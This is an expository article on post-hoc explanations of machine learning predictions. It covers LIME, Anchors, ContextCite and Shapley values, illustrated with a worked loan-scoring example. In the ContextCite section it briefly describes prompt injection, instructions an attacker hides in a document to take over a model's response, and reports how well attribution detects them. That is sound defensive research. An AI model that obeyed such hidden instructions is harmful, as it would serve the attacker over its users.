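# Post-hoc explanations of individual machine learning predictions

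## What does it mean to explain one prediction after the fact?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine learning model's prediction that a separate procedure produces after the model has been trained. The prediction might be a credit score, a diagnosis or the label on a photograph. The procedure takes the trained model and the input for that prediction, and returns something a person can read: a list of numbers, an altered version of the input, or a handful of past records. The wider field is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. In the *Introduction* to the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar (2025) dates the field's rapid growth to around 2015.

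People want such accounts because a model can predict well for bad reasons. Molnar collects several cases, including an image classifier that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background and a whale detector that relied on quirks of the audio files. None of these flaws lowered the models' scores on test data. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells a more worrying case, in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. In the records, these patients did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their death rate.

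### A trained model and its parts

A model is a formula or program that turns inputs into an output. Each input variable is a feature, and the output is the prediction. Take an invented loan model with two yes-or-no features, steady income (a) and low debt (b), each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no. It computes

score = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.3ab

and the lender approves any application that scores 0.6 or more. Only four kinds of applicant exist.

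| Steady income (a) | Low debt (b) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.2 | refuse |
| yes | no | 0.5 | refuse |
| no | yes | 0.3 | refuse |
| yes | yes | 0.9 | approve |

The four numbers in the formula (0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3) are the model's parameters. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines parameters as the values a model learns during training, as opposed to the settings that a person supplies. Training this model requires records of past borrowers, each with the two features and a label, 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. It also requires a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. A common loss is the squared difference. The model gives a borrower with both features a score of 0.9, so the loss is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, if that borrower repaid and 0.9², or 0.81, if not. Training searches for the parameters that minimize the average loss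 over all the records. With squared loss, each of this model's scores ends up equal to the share of past borrowers of that kind who repaid. The formula above would therefore result from records in which 20% of borrowers with neither feature repaid, 50% of those with income only, 30% of those with low debt only and 90% of those with both.

Larger models allow no such shortcut, so they are trained in small steps using a gradient. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the gradient as a list with one entry per parameter, showing how much the error would rise or fall if that parameter increased by a tiny amount. The training program then moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the error. For the borrower with both features who repaid, raising the first parameter from 0.2 to 0.21 lifts the score to 0.91 and cuts the loss from 0.01 to 0.0081. The gradient entry for that parameter is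 −0.2, which means the loss falls at a rate of 0.2 per unit increase, so on this record alone the program would raise the parameter slightly. Repeating such steps is called gradient descent. In *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025), it stops once successive steps differ by less than a preset tolerance.

Several explanation methods use the gradient of the prediction with respect to the inputs, which is the rate at which the prediction changes as the inputs change while the parameters stay fixed. Training uses a different gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change.

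A neural network is a model built from layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, using parameters as the weights, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. LeCun and colleagues estimated that a typical deep-learning system in 2015 had hundreds of millions of adjustable weights, and the largest language models now have many times that. Nobody can find a reason for one prediction by reading through so many weights. The loan model needs no separate explanation because its whole formula fits on one line, but it is a useful test case because a reader can check any method's explanation against that formula.

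As in large models, the features in this model interact, so the effect of each depends on the value of the other. Steady income adds 0.3 to an applicant's score if their debt is high and 0.6 if it is low. Low debt adds 0.1 without steady income and 0.4 with it.

Suppose the applicant with both features asks how much of the 0.9 came from each. Any answer needs a baseline, a reference input to compare with. The applicant with neither feature is a natural choice, and it leaves 0.7 to divide between the two features. If we credit each feature with what it adds on its own, income gets 0.3 and low debt gets 0.1, leaving 0.3 unassigned. If we credit each with what would be lost without it, income gets 0.6 and low debt gets 0.4, which add up to 1.0 instead of 0.7. The two approaches disagree because the last term, 0.3ab, belongs to both features together. A method that returns one number per feature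 therefore needs a rule for splitting this joint 0.3, and the formula alone doesn't determine which rule is right.

### After training, and for one case

Post-hoc explanation methods are applied to a model after training and leave it unchanged. The alternative is to choose a model that people can understand directly. Molnar's chapter *Methods Overview* gives the example of choosing logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, over a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Lipton notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression and cited interpretability as a reason.

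Post-hoc methods are appealing because they provide an explanation without requiring anyone to give up an accurate model. But Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the explanation may not follow the true basis of the prediction, because a different procedure produces it. Lipton compares this to how people explain their own decisions. The way someone reaches a decision may well differ from the way they later explain it, but listeners still find the explanation useful.

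The boundary between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations is not sharp. Molnar points out that even logistic regression coefficients mean little to a reader until converted into odds ratios, and that calculating effects on the probability scale already looks like a post-hoc method.

A local explanation concerns one prediction, unlike a global explanation, which concerns the model's behavior over all inputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define a local explanation as the output *E*(*f*, *x*₀) of an algorithm that takes a function *f* (the model) and a point *x*₀ (the case). The same model may have different explanations at different points. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel of an image may produce a very different map of the pixels that matter most.

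The loan model shows how much the two scopes can differ. Lower debt would change the decision for the applicant with steady income and high debt, but not for the applicant with neither steady income nor low debt, whose score would only rise from 0.2 to 0.3. A global summary averages over such differences. If half of the applicants with steady income have low debt, and so do half of those without, then steady income adds 0.45 to the score on average, though it doesn't add 0.45 for any individual applicant. A lender checking a policy may want this average, but it is of little use to a person whose application failed.

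### What the methods vary

The most useful way to group explanation methods is by what they examine. Local surrogates, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations vary the input and record how the output changes. Gradient methods and internal tracing use quantities from inside the network. Influence functions estimate how the prediction depends on the training examples.

| Method | What it works on | Question it answers | What it requires |
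|---|---|---|---|
| Local surrogate | the input | What simple model matches this one for cases close to this case? | running the model on chosen inputs |
| Shapley values | the input | How much of the score goes to each feature? | running the model on chosen inputs, and a baseline |
| Counterfactual explanation | the input | What change to the input would alter the decision? | running the model on chosen inputs |
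| Gradients | rates of change, computed through the network | How sensitive is the output to a small change in each input? | the model's parameters |
| Internal tracing | activations inside the network | Which internal parts carried the computation? | the parameters and activations |
| Influence functions | the training set | Which training examples raised or lowered this output? | the parameters, the loss and the training data |

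Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide attribution in nearly the same way, into attribution to input features, to training data and to internal components. They observe that three research communities have worked on these largely in isolation, using different words for similar ideas. They class most gradient methods as feature attribution because the result is one number for each input feature, even though computing it requires access to the network. They also argue that the three kinds differ more in perspective than in technique. For example, researchers have applied the Shapley value to features, training examples and individual neurons, so a reader cannot tell what an explanation is about from the name of the technique alone.

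The questions in the table differ enough that several answers about one case can all be correct. For the applicant with steady income and high debt, who was refused with a score of 0.5, a counterfactual explanation would be that the score would have been 0.9 with low debt. A feature attribution would give one number for income and another for debt. An influence function would identify past borrowers whose records pushed the score up or down. The applicant can act on the counterfactual, while the list of borrowers would be more useful to a bank employee looking for errors in old records.

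Which explanations someone can produce depends on what they have access to. Methods that only require running the model are what Molnar calls model-agnostic, meaning they work the same way on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or the loan formula. An outside auditor who can submit invented applications and see the scores could use any of them. Gradients and tracing require access to the model's internals, which companies often keep private. Influence functions require the most access because they also use the training records, which for a lender are other people's financial histories. An ordinary applicant, who submits one application and receives one decision, can't use any of these methods and depends on someone else to run them.

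The methods have separate origins. Influence functions come from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel and others worked out in the 1970s how much a single observation could change an estimate. Cook and Weisberg used the idea to find influential points in linear regression in 1980, and Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning models in 2017. Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a group of cooperating players, and Lundberg and Lee built the SHAP method on it in 2017. Simonyan and colleagues were using gradients by 2013 to show which pixels mattered for an image classifier's output, and Sundararajan and colleagues refined the approach in 2017 with integrated gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, the best-known local surrogate method, in 2016, and Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017. Much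 of the work on tracing a network's internal components is more recent; Zhang and colleagues cite examples from 2020 and 2022.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation can convince its reader and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction.

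Suppose the lender explains its model this way: everyone starts at 0.2, steady income adds 0.3, low debt adds 0.1, and 0.6 is enough for a loan. This explanation is short and sensible, and it gives the correct score for three of the four kinds of applicant. But it leaves out the interaction between income and debt, so it gives the successful applicant 0.6, just enough for a loan, when the model's score is 0.9. It also implies that an applicant with steady income and high debt would gain only 0.1 by clearing the debt, when the gain would be 0.4. Nobody who saw only the decisions could catch these errors, because the explanation gives the correct decision for all four kinds of applicant.

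Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap between plausible and faithful explanations with a system trained on human-written explanations to write its own. This training rewards text that resembles what a person would say, but it doesn't tie the text to the model's computation. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case in some settings. In court, for example, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. Lipton makes a similar point about human institutions, citing reports that admissions decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

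Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from plausibility and faithfulness, and holds that an explanation needs all three.

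Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so there is nearly always some input on which it departs from the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that looking for such counterexamples is no longer productive. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or in a given region of the inputs. By that standard, the lender's simplified account does well for the two kinds of applicant without steady income, because it correctly gives their scores and the effect of changing their debt. It fails for the two kinds with steady income, for whom debt decides the outcome.

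## How does a simple model fitted around one input explain it?

A model with millions of parameters may still behave simply over a small range of inputs, much as a curved road looks straight over a few metres. A local surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one near a single input, so that a person can read the simple model instead. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents a version called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations).

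### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are words, and for an image they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A vector of ones and zeros records which parts are present, so the original input is all ones. The parts can differ from the features the model uses. For example, a text classifier may convert each word into a long list of numbers, but the explanation still refers to words.

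The program then makes altered copies of the input by deleting randomly chosen words or greying out randomly chosen superpixels. It runs the model on every copy, weights each copy by its closeness to the original, and fits a linear model to the outputs. The coefficients are the explanation. A positive coefficient means that the word or superpixel raises the original model's output for inputs near this one.

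Formally, the explanation of a case *x* is the surrogate *g*, from some family *G* of simple models, that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the model, L is a loss that measures how badly *g* imitates *f*, πₓ is the proximity kernel that sets the weights, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted sum of squared differences over the altered copies,

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

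where *z* is an altered copy and *z*′ is its vector of ones and zeros. The kernel is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A small σ makes the weights fall off quickly, so only close copies matter.

The penalty Ω keeps the explanation short, and Ribeiro and colleagues set it to allow at most *K* parts a nonzero coefficient. Searching every set of *K* parts would take too long, so they chose the parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. They then fitted the coefficients of those parts by least squares. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

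In one of their examples, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME gave high coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were from the atheism group.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models whose important words were known. These were logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words for any product review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but it cannot show how well LIME works on a network when nobody knows what its predictions depend on. To test LIME with people, they deliberately trained a classifier with the snow flaw described earlier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow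 and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw some of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 suggested that it might be using snow. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

### The loan applicant

Consider the loan applicant with steady income and low debt, whose score is 0.9. Switching off a feature here means replacing "yes" with "no", which leaves only four possible inputs, so LIME can use all of them. Suppose the kernel halves a sample's weight for each changed feature. (The exponential kernel does this when D² is the number of changed features and σ is about 1.2.) The best-fitting linear surrogate is then

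g = 0.067 + 0.5a + 0.3b

| Steady income (a) | Low debt (b) | Weight | Model's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.867 |
| yes | no | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.567 |
| no | yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.367 |
| no | no | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.067 |

LIME would assign 0.5 to income and 0.3 to low debt. The surrogate is most accurate for the applicant in question and least accurate for the applicant who differs in both features, as the weighting is designed to ensure. Even for the former, it gives 0.867 where the model gives 0.9, because no straight-line formula can reproduce the interaction term 0.3ab.

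The coefficients depend on the kernel. If each changed feature multiplies a sample's weight by *w*, the coefficients are 0.3 + 0.3/(1 + w) for income and 0.1 + 0.3/(1 + w) for low debt. The fraction 1/(1 + w) appears because the interaction counts only when both features are present, and for either feature, that fraction is the share of the total weight on samples where the other is present.

| Weight factor per changed feature | Income | Low debt | Surrogate's score for this applicant | Surrogate's score for the applicant with neither |
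|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.825 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.867 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.573 | 0.373 | 0.898 | −0.048 |
| approaching 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Each row is the best linear fit for its own weighting, so none is a mistake. The kernel determines how the joint 0.3 is split, which the formula alone left open. Equal weights give each feature half of it, and in this small model the results are also the Shapley values that the next section derives. A very narrow kernel gives the whole 0.3 to each feature, which reproduces the earlier figures for what the applicant would lose without each one, and their excessive total of 1.0. Anyone who reports a LIME coefficient should therefore report the kernel too. In this example income ranks above low debt under every kernel, so the ranking is safer to quote than the sizes of the coefficients.

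The coefficients also depend on the input being explained. When the halving kernel is centred on the applicant who has neither feature, they fall to 0.4 and 0.2, because samples near that applicant rarely have both features.

### What the coefficients converge to

Most tables contain numerical features such as ages and amounts of money. LIME divides the range of each of these features into bins, by default at the quartiles of the training data, and the surrogate's inputs record only whether a sample falls in the same bin as the case being explained. For a linear model explained this way, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the values that the surrogate's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. To make the mathematics tractable, they dropped the complexity penalty and assumed normally distributed samples.

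Under these conditions, each coefficient tends towards the feature's slope in the model multiplied by the difference between the feature's weighted average inside the case's bin and its weighted average outside. If the model ignores a feature, the slope is zero and so is the coefficient, which is what a user would want.

LIME can give coefficients of different sizes to features whose slopes are equal in size, because the coefficients also depend on the bins and the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a model equal to 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight irrelevant features added. LIME gave the irrelevant features coefficients near zero, but it gave x₁ about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1. When they narrowed the kernel from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ vanished, because the weighted samples of x₂ centred on the middle of its bin and so had the same average inside the bin as outside it.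 A user who saw only this explanation would conclude that the model ignored x₂.

They also proved that the surrogate's prediction for the case itself generally differs from the model's, no matter how many samples LIME draws. The surrogate's inputs include only the bin the case falls in, not its position within that bin.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends the analysis to LIME's default settings and to other models. For models that divide the inputs into regions, such as decision trees, it reports artifacts that may mislead the reader. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives a formula for the limit when the parts are words. It also shows that LIME is linear in the model, so if one model averages two others, its coefficients are the averages of theirs. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) connects LIME to integrated gradients, a method covered later.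 When the model is smooth, the coefficient of a superpixel resembles the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

### Weak points and repairs

The theory describes the limit of many samples, but two actual runs of LIME on the same case draw different samples and may disagree. In the loan model, a run that never drew the applicant with neither feature would give weights of 0.6 for income and 0.4 for low debt. Missing the applicant with income alone would give 0.6 and 0.1, and missing the applicant with low debt alone would give 0.3 and 0.4. Thousands of samples would include all four applicants, but they would miss most of the more than one billion combinations of 30 yes-or-no features.

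In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) measured this effect using a random forest and census records. For each of 250 people, Burger drew two sets of 1,500 samples from the same pool and fitted a LIME surrogate to each set. The top-ranked feature differed between the two surrogates for 8% of the people.

The simplest fix is to draw more samples. The error shrinks only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. S-LIME keeps adding samples until a statistical test indicates that the selected features are stable. BayesLIME gives an uncertainty range for each coefficient.

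Explanations can also change when the case changes slightly. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, added small random noise to 30 records about food security in Madagascar and compared the explanations before and after. On a scale where 1 means no change, LIME scored between 0.66 and 0.76 across six models. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, scored 0.90 on a random forest and 0.98 on a boosted-tree model, but 0.69 on a neural network, where LIME scored 0.74. LIME draws new samples on each run, so its scores reflect both the added noise and ordinary variation between runs.

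Choosing the kernel width is harder than choosing the number of samples, because a wider kernel produces steadier coefficients but describes a less local region. For tables, LIME's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, consider too wide to be local. Burger showed that a wide neighbourhood can hide errors near the case. He tested a neural network that separated two interlocking crescents of points, using 50 cases close to the boundary between them. A logistic surrogate fitted around each case had a mean squared error of 0.054 over its whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the case. Only 4.3% of the samples fell in that inner region, so they barely affected the average. At the cases themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average.

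OptiLIME, another variant, searches for the width that makes explanations most stable while keeping the surrogate's fidelity above a level the user sets. Burger's remedy is to measure fidelity near the case separately, on samples not used in the fit.

Altered inputs may also be unlike anything in the real data. Burger took five numerical features from the census records and added independent random noise to each. About 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Someone with zero for both has an even chance of getting a negative value on each, so at least one is negative three times in four. Noise that preserved the correlations between features produced no fewer impossible records.

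Burger tested LIME's own sampler on a different set of six features and found that it broke such physical rules in only 0.2% of samples. But a detector of unusual records flagged 36% of LIME's samples, compared with 10% of real people's records that it was not trained on. A surrogate fitted to such samples partly describes the model's behavior on records unlike those of real people.

One fix is to draw samples from real records that resemble the case. When Burger used the 150 nearest training records instead of LIME's sampler, the surrogate's squared error on real neighbours fell from 0.017 to 0.006, and the top-ranked feature changed in 90% of cases. The two samplers differ in several ways, so more realistic samples may not account for the whole improvement. Other variants learn to generate plausible samples. MPS-LIME accounts for dependencies between features, and CVAE-LIME uses a neural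 network trained to produce realistic records.

Even with better samples, the coefficients remain uncertain. Burger shuffled columns of the resampled records, which broke up the combinations of features, and refitted the surrogates. The top-ranked feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, while the error on real neighbours stayed almost the same. Two surrogates can approximate the model equally well and still rank its features differently, so a high fidelity score does not show that the coefficients are right.

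The last weakness is that a linear surrogate cannot follow a curved boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the case, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. Several later methods use a more flexible surrogate.

Shrestha and colleagues built their surrogate, called HF-LIME, from hinge functions, which stay at zero up to some value of a feature and then rise in a straight line. They also sampled directly from the neighbourhood of the case, instead of sampling widely and giving distant samples little weight. They tested HF-LIME on five datasets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths, measuring error on 50,000 fresh samples. Its average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. Much of this gain came from the sampling, since LEMON, an earlier method that combines the same sampling with a linear surrogate, had an error 47% lower than LIME's.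 HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's, which is the better estimate of what the flexible surrogate added. The test samples came from the distribution that HF-LIME and LEMON had trained on, which favours both over LIME, although the researchers chose that distribution to match LIME's weights closely.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports an even larger gain on California house prices, where fidelity rose from 0.297 with linear LIME to 0.960 with a neural decision tree, a tree with a neural network's flexibility. On a diabetes dataset the gain was small, from 0.886 to 0.920, and an ordinary decision tree scored only 0.562. A flexible surrogate therefore helps most where the model curves sharply.

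A more flexible surrogate gives an explanation that is harder to read. In the loan model, a surrogate with a product term would recover the exact formula under any kernel, so the choice of kernel would no longer affect the explanation. But a reader who wanted one number per feature would again have to divide the joint 0.3 between the features. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the many variants of LIME, including versions for graphs, survival models and time series.

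### A rule in place of coefficients

LIME does not indicate how far from the input its coefficients hold. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin addressed this in *Anchors* (2018) by replacing the linear surrogate with an if-then rule. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the input, under which the model's decision almost always stays the same when the other features change.

A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying its conditions that receive the same decision as the case. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the conditions. The method searches for rules whose precision exceeds a threshold, such as 95%, and gives priority to those with the most coverage. It builds a rule by adding one condition at a time and sampling inputs to estimate the precision of each candidate rule.

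Suppose the four kinds of loan applicant are equally common. For the approved applicant, the rule "steady income" has a precision of 50%, because half the applicants with steady income are refused. Adding "low debt" raises the precision to 100% and gives a coverage of 25%. This anchor shows that approval required both features, which the coefficients 0.5 and 0.3 do not show. For the applicant with neither feature, "no steady income" and "high debt" each guarantee refusal with a coverage of 50%, so precision and coverage give no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

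An anchor describes the model's decision but not its score, so it doesn't distinguish a narrow refusal from a clear one. Its precision also depends on which inputs the method samples, just as LIME's coefficients depend on the kernel. If 90% of applicants with steady income also had low debt, the rule "steady income" would have a precision of 90%, even if the model stayed the same.

### Which sentences a language model used

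The same approach works on the text that a language model reads before it answers. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) treats each sentence of the supplied documents as a part that can be present or absent. It deletes about half of the sentences at random, computes the probability p that the model would still write its original response, and repeats this with other random selections. It then uses Lasso to fit a linear surrogate that predicts the response's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), based on which sentences remain, and each sentence's coefficient is its score. Log-odds suit a linear formula better than probabilities do because they can take any value, not just those between 0 and 1.

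In one example, 32 such runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because only two of them had much effect on the response. The method is practical when few sentences matter, because the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total. Even so, an explanation that uses 32 runs takes about 32 times as much computation as the original answer.

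ContextCite gives all its samples equal weight, so it is LIME with a flat kernel. The choice of kernel matters when two sentences contain the same fact. If the score is 1 when at least one of them is present and 0 when both are missing, a very narrow kernel gives each sentence a coefficient of 0, because deleting one changes nothing while the other remains. Equal weights give each a coefficient of 0.5, so the explanation includes both sentences. The resulting linear formula correctly predicts that deleting both would lower the score by 1, but wrongly predicts that deleting only one would lower it by 0.5.

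Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with the models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks, two of question answering and one of news summaries. They measured how far the response's probability fell when they deleted the highest-scoring sentences, and checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and deleting one sentence at a time. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Both models are small by current standards, though a more limited test on Llama-3-70B gave similar results. Scoring single words instead of sentences worked less well, perhaps because words depend on each other more strongly.

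Llama-3-8B checked its own answers more accurately when given the sentences that ContextCite scored highest than when given the whole context. ContextCite can also expose a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in a document to take over the response. It ranked the injected text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. In two sets of about 20 attacks each on Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% and 85% of cases.

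A sentence with a high score caused the model's response but may not support it. For instance, a sentence should score highly if the response is based on a misreading of it. A sentence that states a fact may also score near zero if the model already learned that fact in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also report that, in longer answers, ContextCite may find no source in the documents for a statement derived from the model's own earlier text. If a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that the person is 34, the age follows from the previous sentence.

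*Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this kind of indirect dependence in conversations between users and AI agents by tracing a response back through earlier turns one step at a time. With ContextCite scoring each step, the tracing recovered the chain of dependence for all four models tested. However, *TracLLM* (2025) reports that ContextCite performs worse than the best methods on long contexts.

ContextCite also needs the probability of the response, which some commercial services do not provide. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) instead measures how far the outputs shift when words are removed from the prompt, and fits a weighted surrogate to those shifts. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also applies LIME to whole sentences of a prompt and restores its proximity weights.

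None of these surrogates comes with a guarantee of how accurate its scores are. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved such a guarantee for a narrower question, the effect of deleting each part of the prompt on its own. Their method fades parts out gradually instead of deleting them, and uses derivatives of the model's output along random directions to estimate the effects of all the single deletions together. For a given accuracy, the number of model evaluations does not grow with the length of the prompt. The guarantee assumes that the higher-order effects of fading parts out shrink quickly, and the method needs access to the model's internals. So far the evidence that real models meet the assumption comes from what Liaw and colleagues call a proof of concept, a test on one prompt of 12 passages with a model of about a billion parameters.

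## How do Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs?

How LIME splits a joint effect between features depends on its kernel. The Shapley value instead uses a fixed rule, which Lloyd Shapley derived from a short list of properties that a fair division should have. The rule applies to cooperative games, which have a set of players and a value function v. For any group S of players, called a coalition, v(S) is the amount they would earn together. If the players join one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the change in the total when that player joins, averaged over every possible order of joining.

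Shapley values explain a prediction by treating the features as players. The loan applicant has steady income and low debt, and the baseline is an applicant with neither. A coalition's value is the model's score when the features in it are set to the loan applicant's values and the rest to the baseline's. The score is 0.2 for the empty coalition, 0.5 for income alone, 0.3 for low debt alone, and 0.9 for both together.

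| Order of joining | Income adds | Low debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| income, then debt | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| debt, then income | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two averages add up to 0.7, which is exactly the difference between the applicant's 0.9 and the baseline's 0.2. For n players, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain player i. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two players, this share is always one half.

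### Why this rule and no other

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) lists four properties that together uniquely determine the formula. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole gain. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every coalition. A null player, who never adds anything, must get zero. Linearity means that if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of their shares in those two.

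The loan model shows why only one division satisfies all four. Linearity lets us divide each term of the formula separately. Debt is a null player in the term 0.3a, so income gets all of that 0.3, and likewise debt gets all of the 0.1 in 0.1b. In the term 0.3ab, neither feature adds anything without the other, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 0.15. The totals are 0.45 for income and 0.25 for debt. The equal split of the joint 0.3 depends on symmetry, which is a convention about fairness and not a fact about the model. A lender who thought that a steady income had allowed the applicant to pay off debts might prefer to give income a larger share.

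Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, using a slightly different list of properties. Their "local accuracy" is efficiency, and "missingness" gives zero to any feature absent from the input. "Consistency" means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, its share must not fall. They held that these three properties were enough and that symmetry was redundant. Van Batenburg (2025) gives a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* and proves that the three properties are enough once symmetry is added. In the loan model, too, a rule that always adds income before debt satisfies all three properties, but it gives income 0.3 and debt 0.4, crediting debt with the entire joint effect.

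### The choice of baseline

The refused applicant with steady income and high debt has a score of 0.5. The same formula gives this applicant very different explanations depending on the baseline.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Difference to divide | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither feature | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| low debt only | 0.3 | +0.2 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| both features (approved) | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
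| all four kinds, equally common | 0.475 | +0.025 | 0.1875 | −0.1625 |

When the baseline has neither feature, debt gets 0, even though lowering the applicant's debt would win approval. The applicant and the baseline both have high debt, so debt cannot account for any difference between their scores. When the baseline is an approved applicant, income gets 0 because both applicants have the same income, and debt gets the whole difference of −0.4.

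All of these numbers are correct, because a Shapley value explains the gap between two scores. Income explains why this applicant scored higher than a person with neither feature, and debt explains why the applicant fell short of approval. What the applicant could do next is a separate question. The −0.4 matches the effect of clearing the debt only because this applicant and the approved one differ in nothing else.

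SHAP usually compares a case with many records instead of one. The last row of the table averages the shares for four baselines, one of which is the applicant's own profile and contributes zeros. The average of −0.1625 for debt is not the effect of any actual change to an application. Anyone who reports SHAP values should therefore state which records served as the baseline.

### When features are correlated

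A model usually cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so SHAP needs a way to fill them in. Lundberg and Lee defined the value of a coalition as the model's expected output given the features in it,

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

where x_S stands for the case's values of the features in S. This is the conditional value function. It is hard to estimate, so they suggested treating the features as independent, which gives the marginal (or interventional) value function,

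v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

This version draws the missing features from the whole population, regardless of the known features' values. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation, and note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

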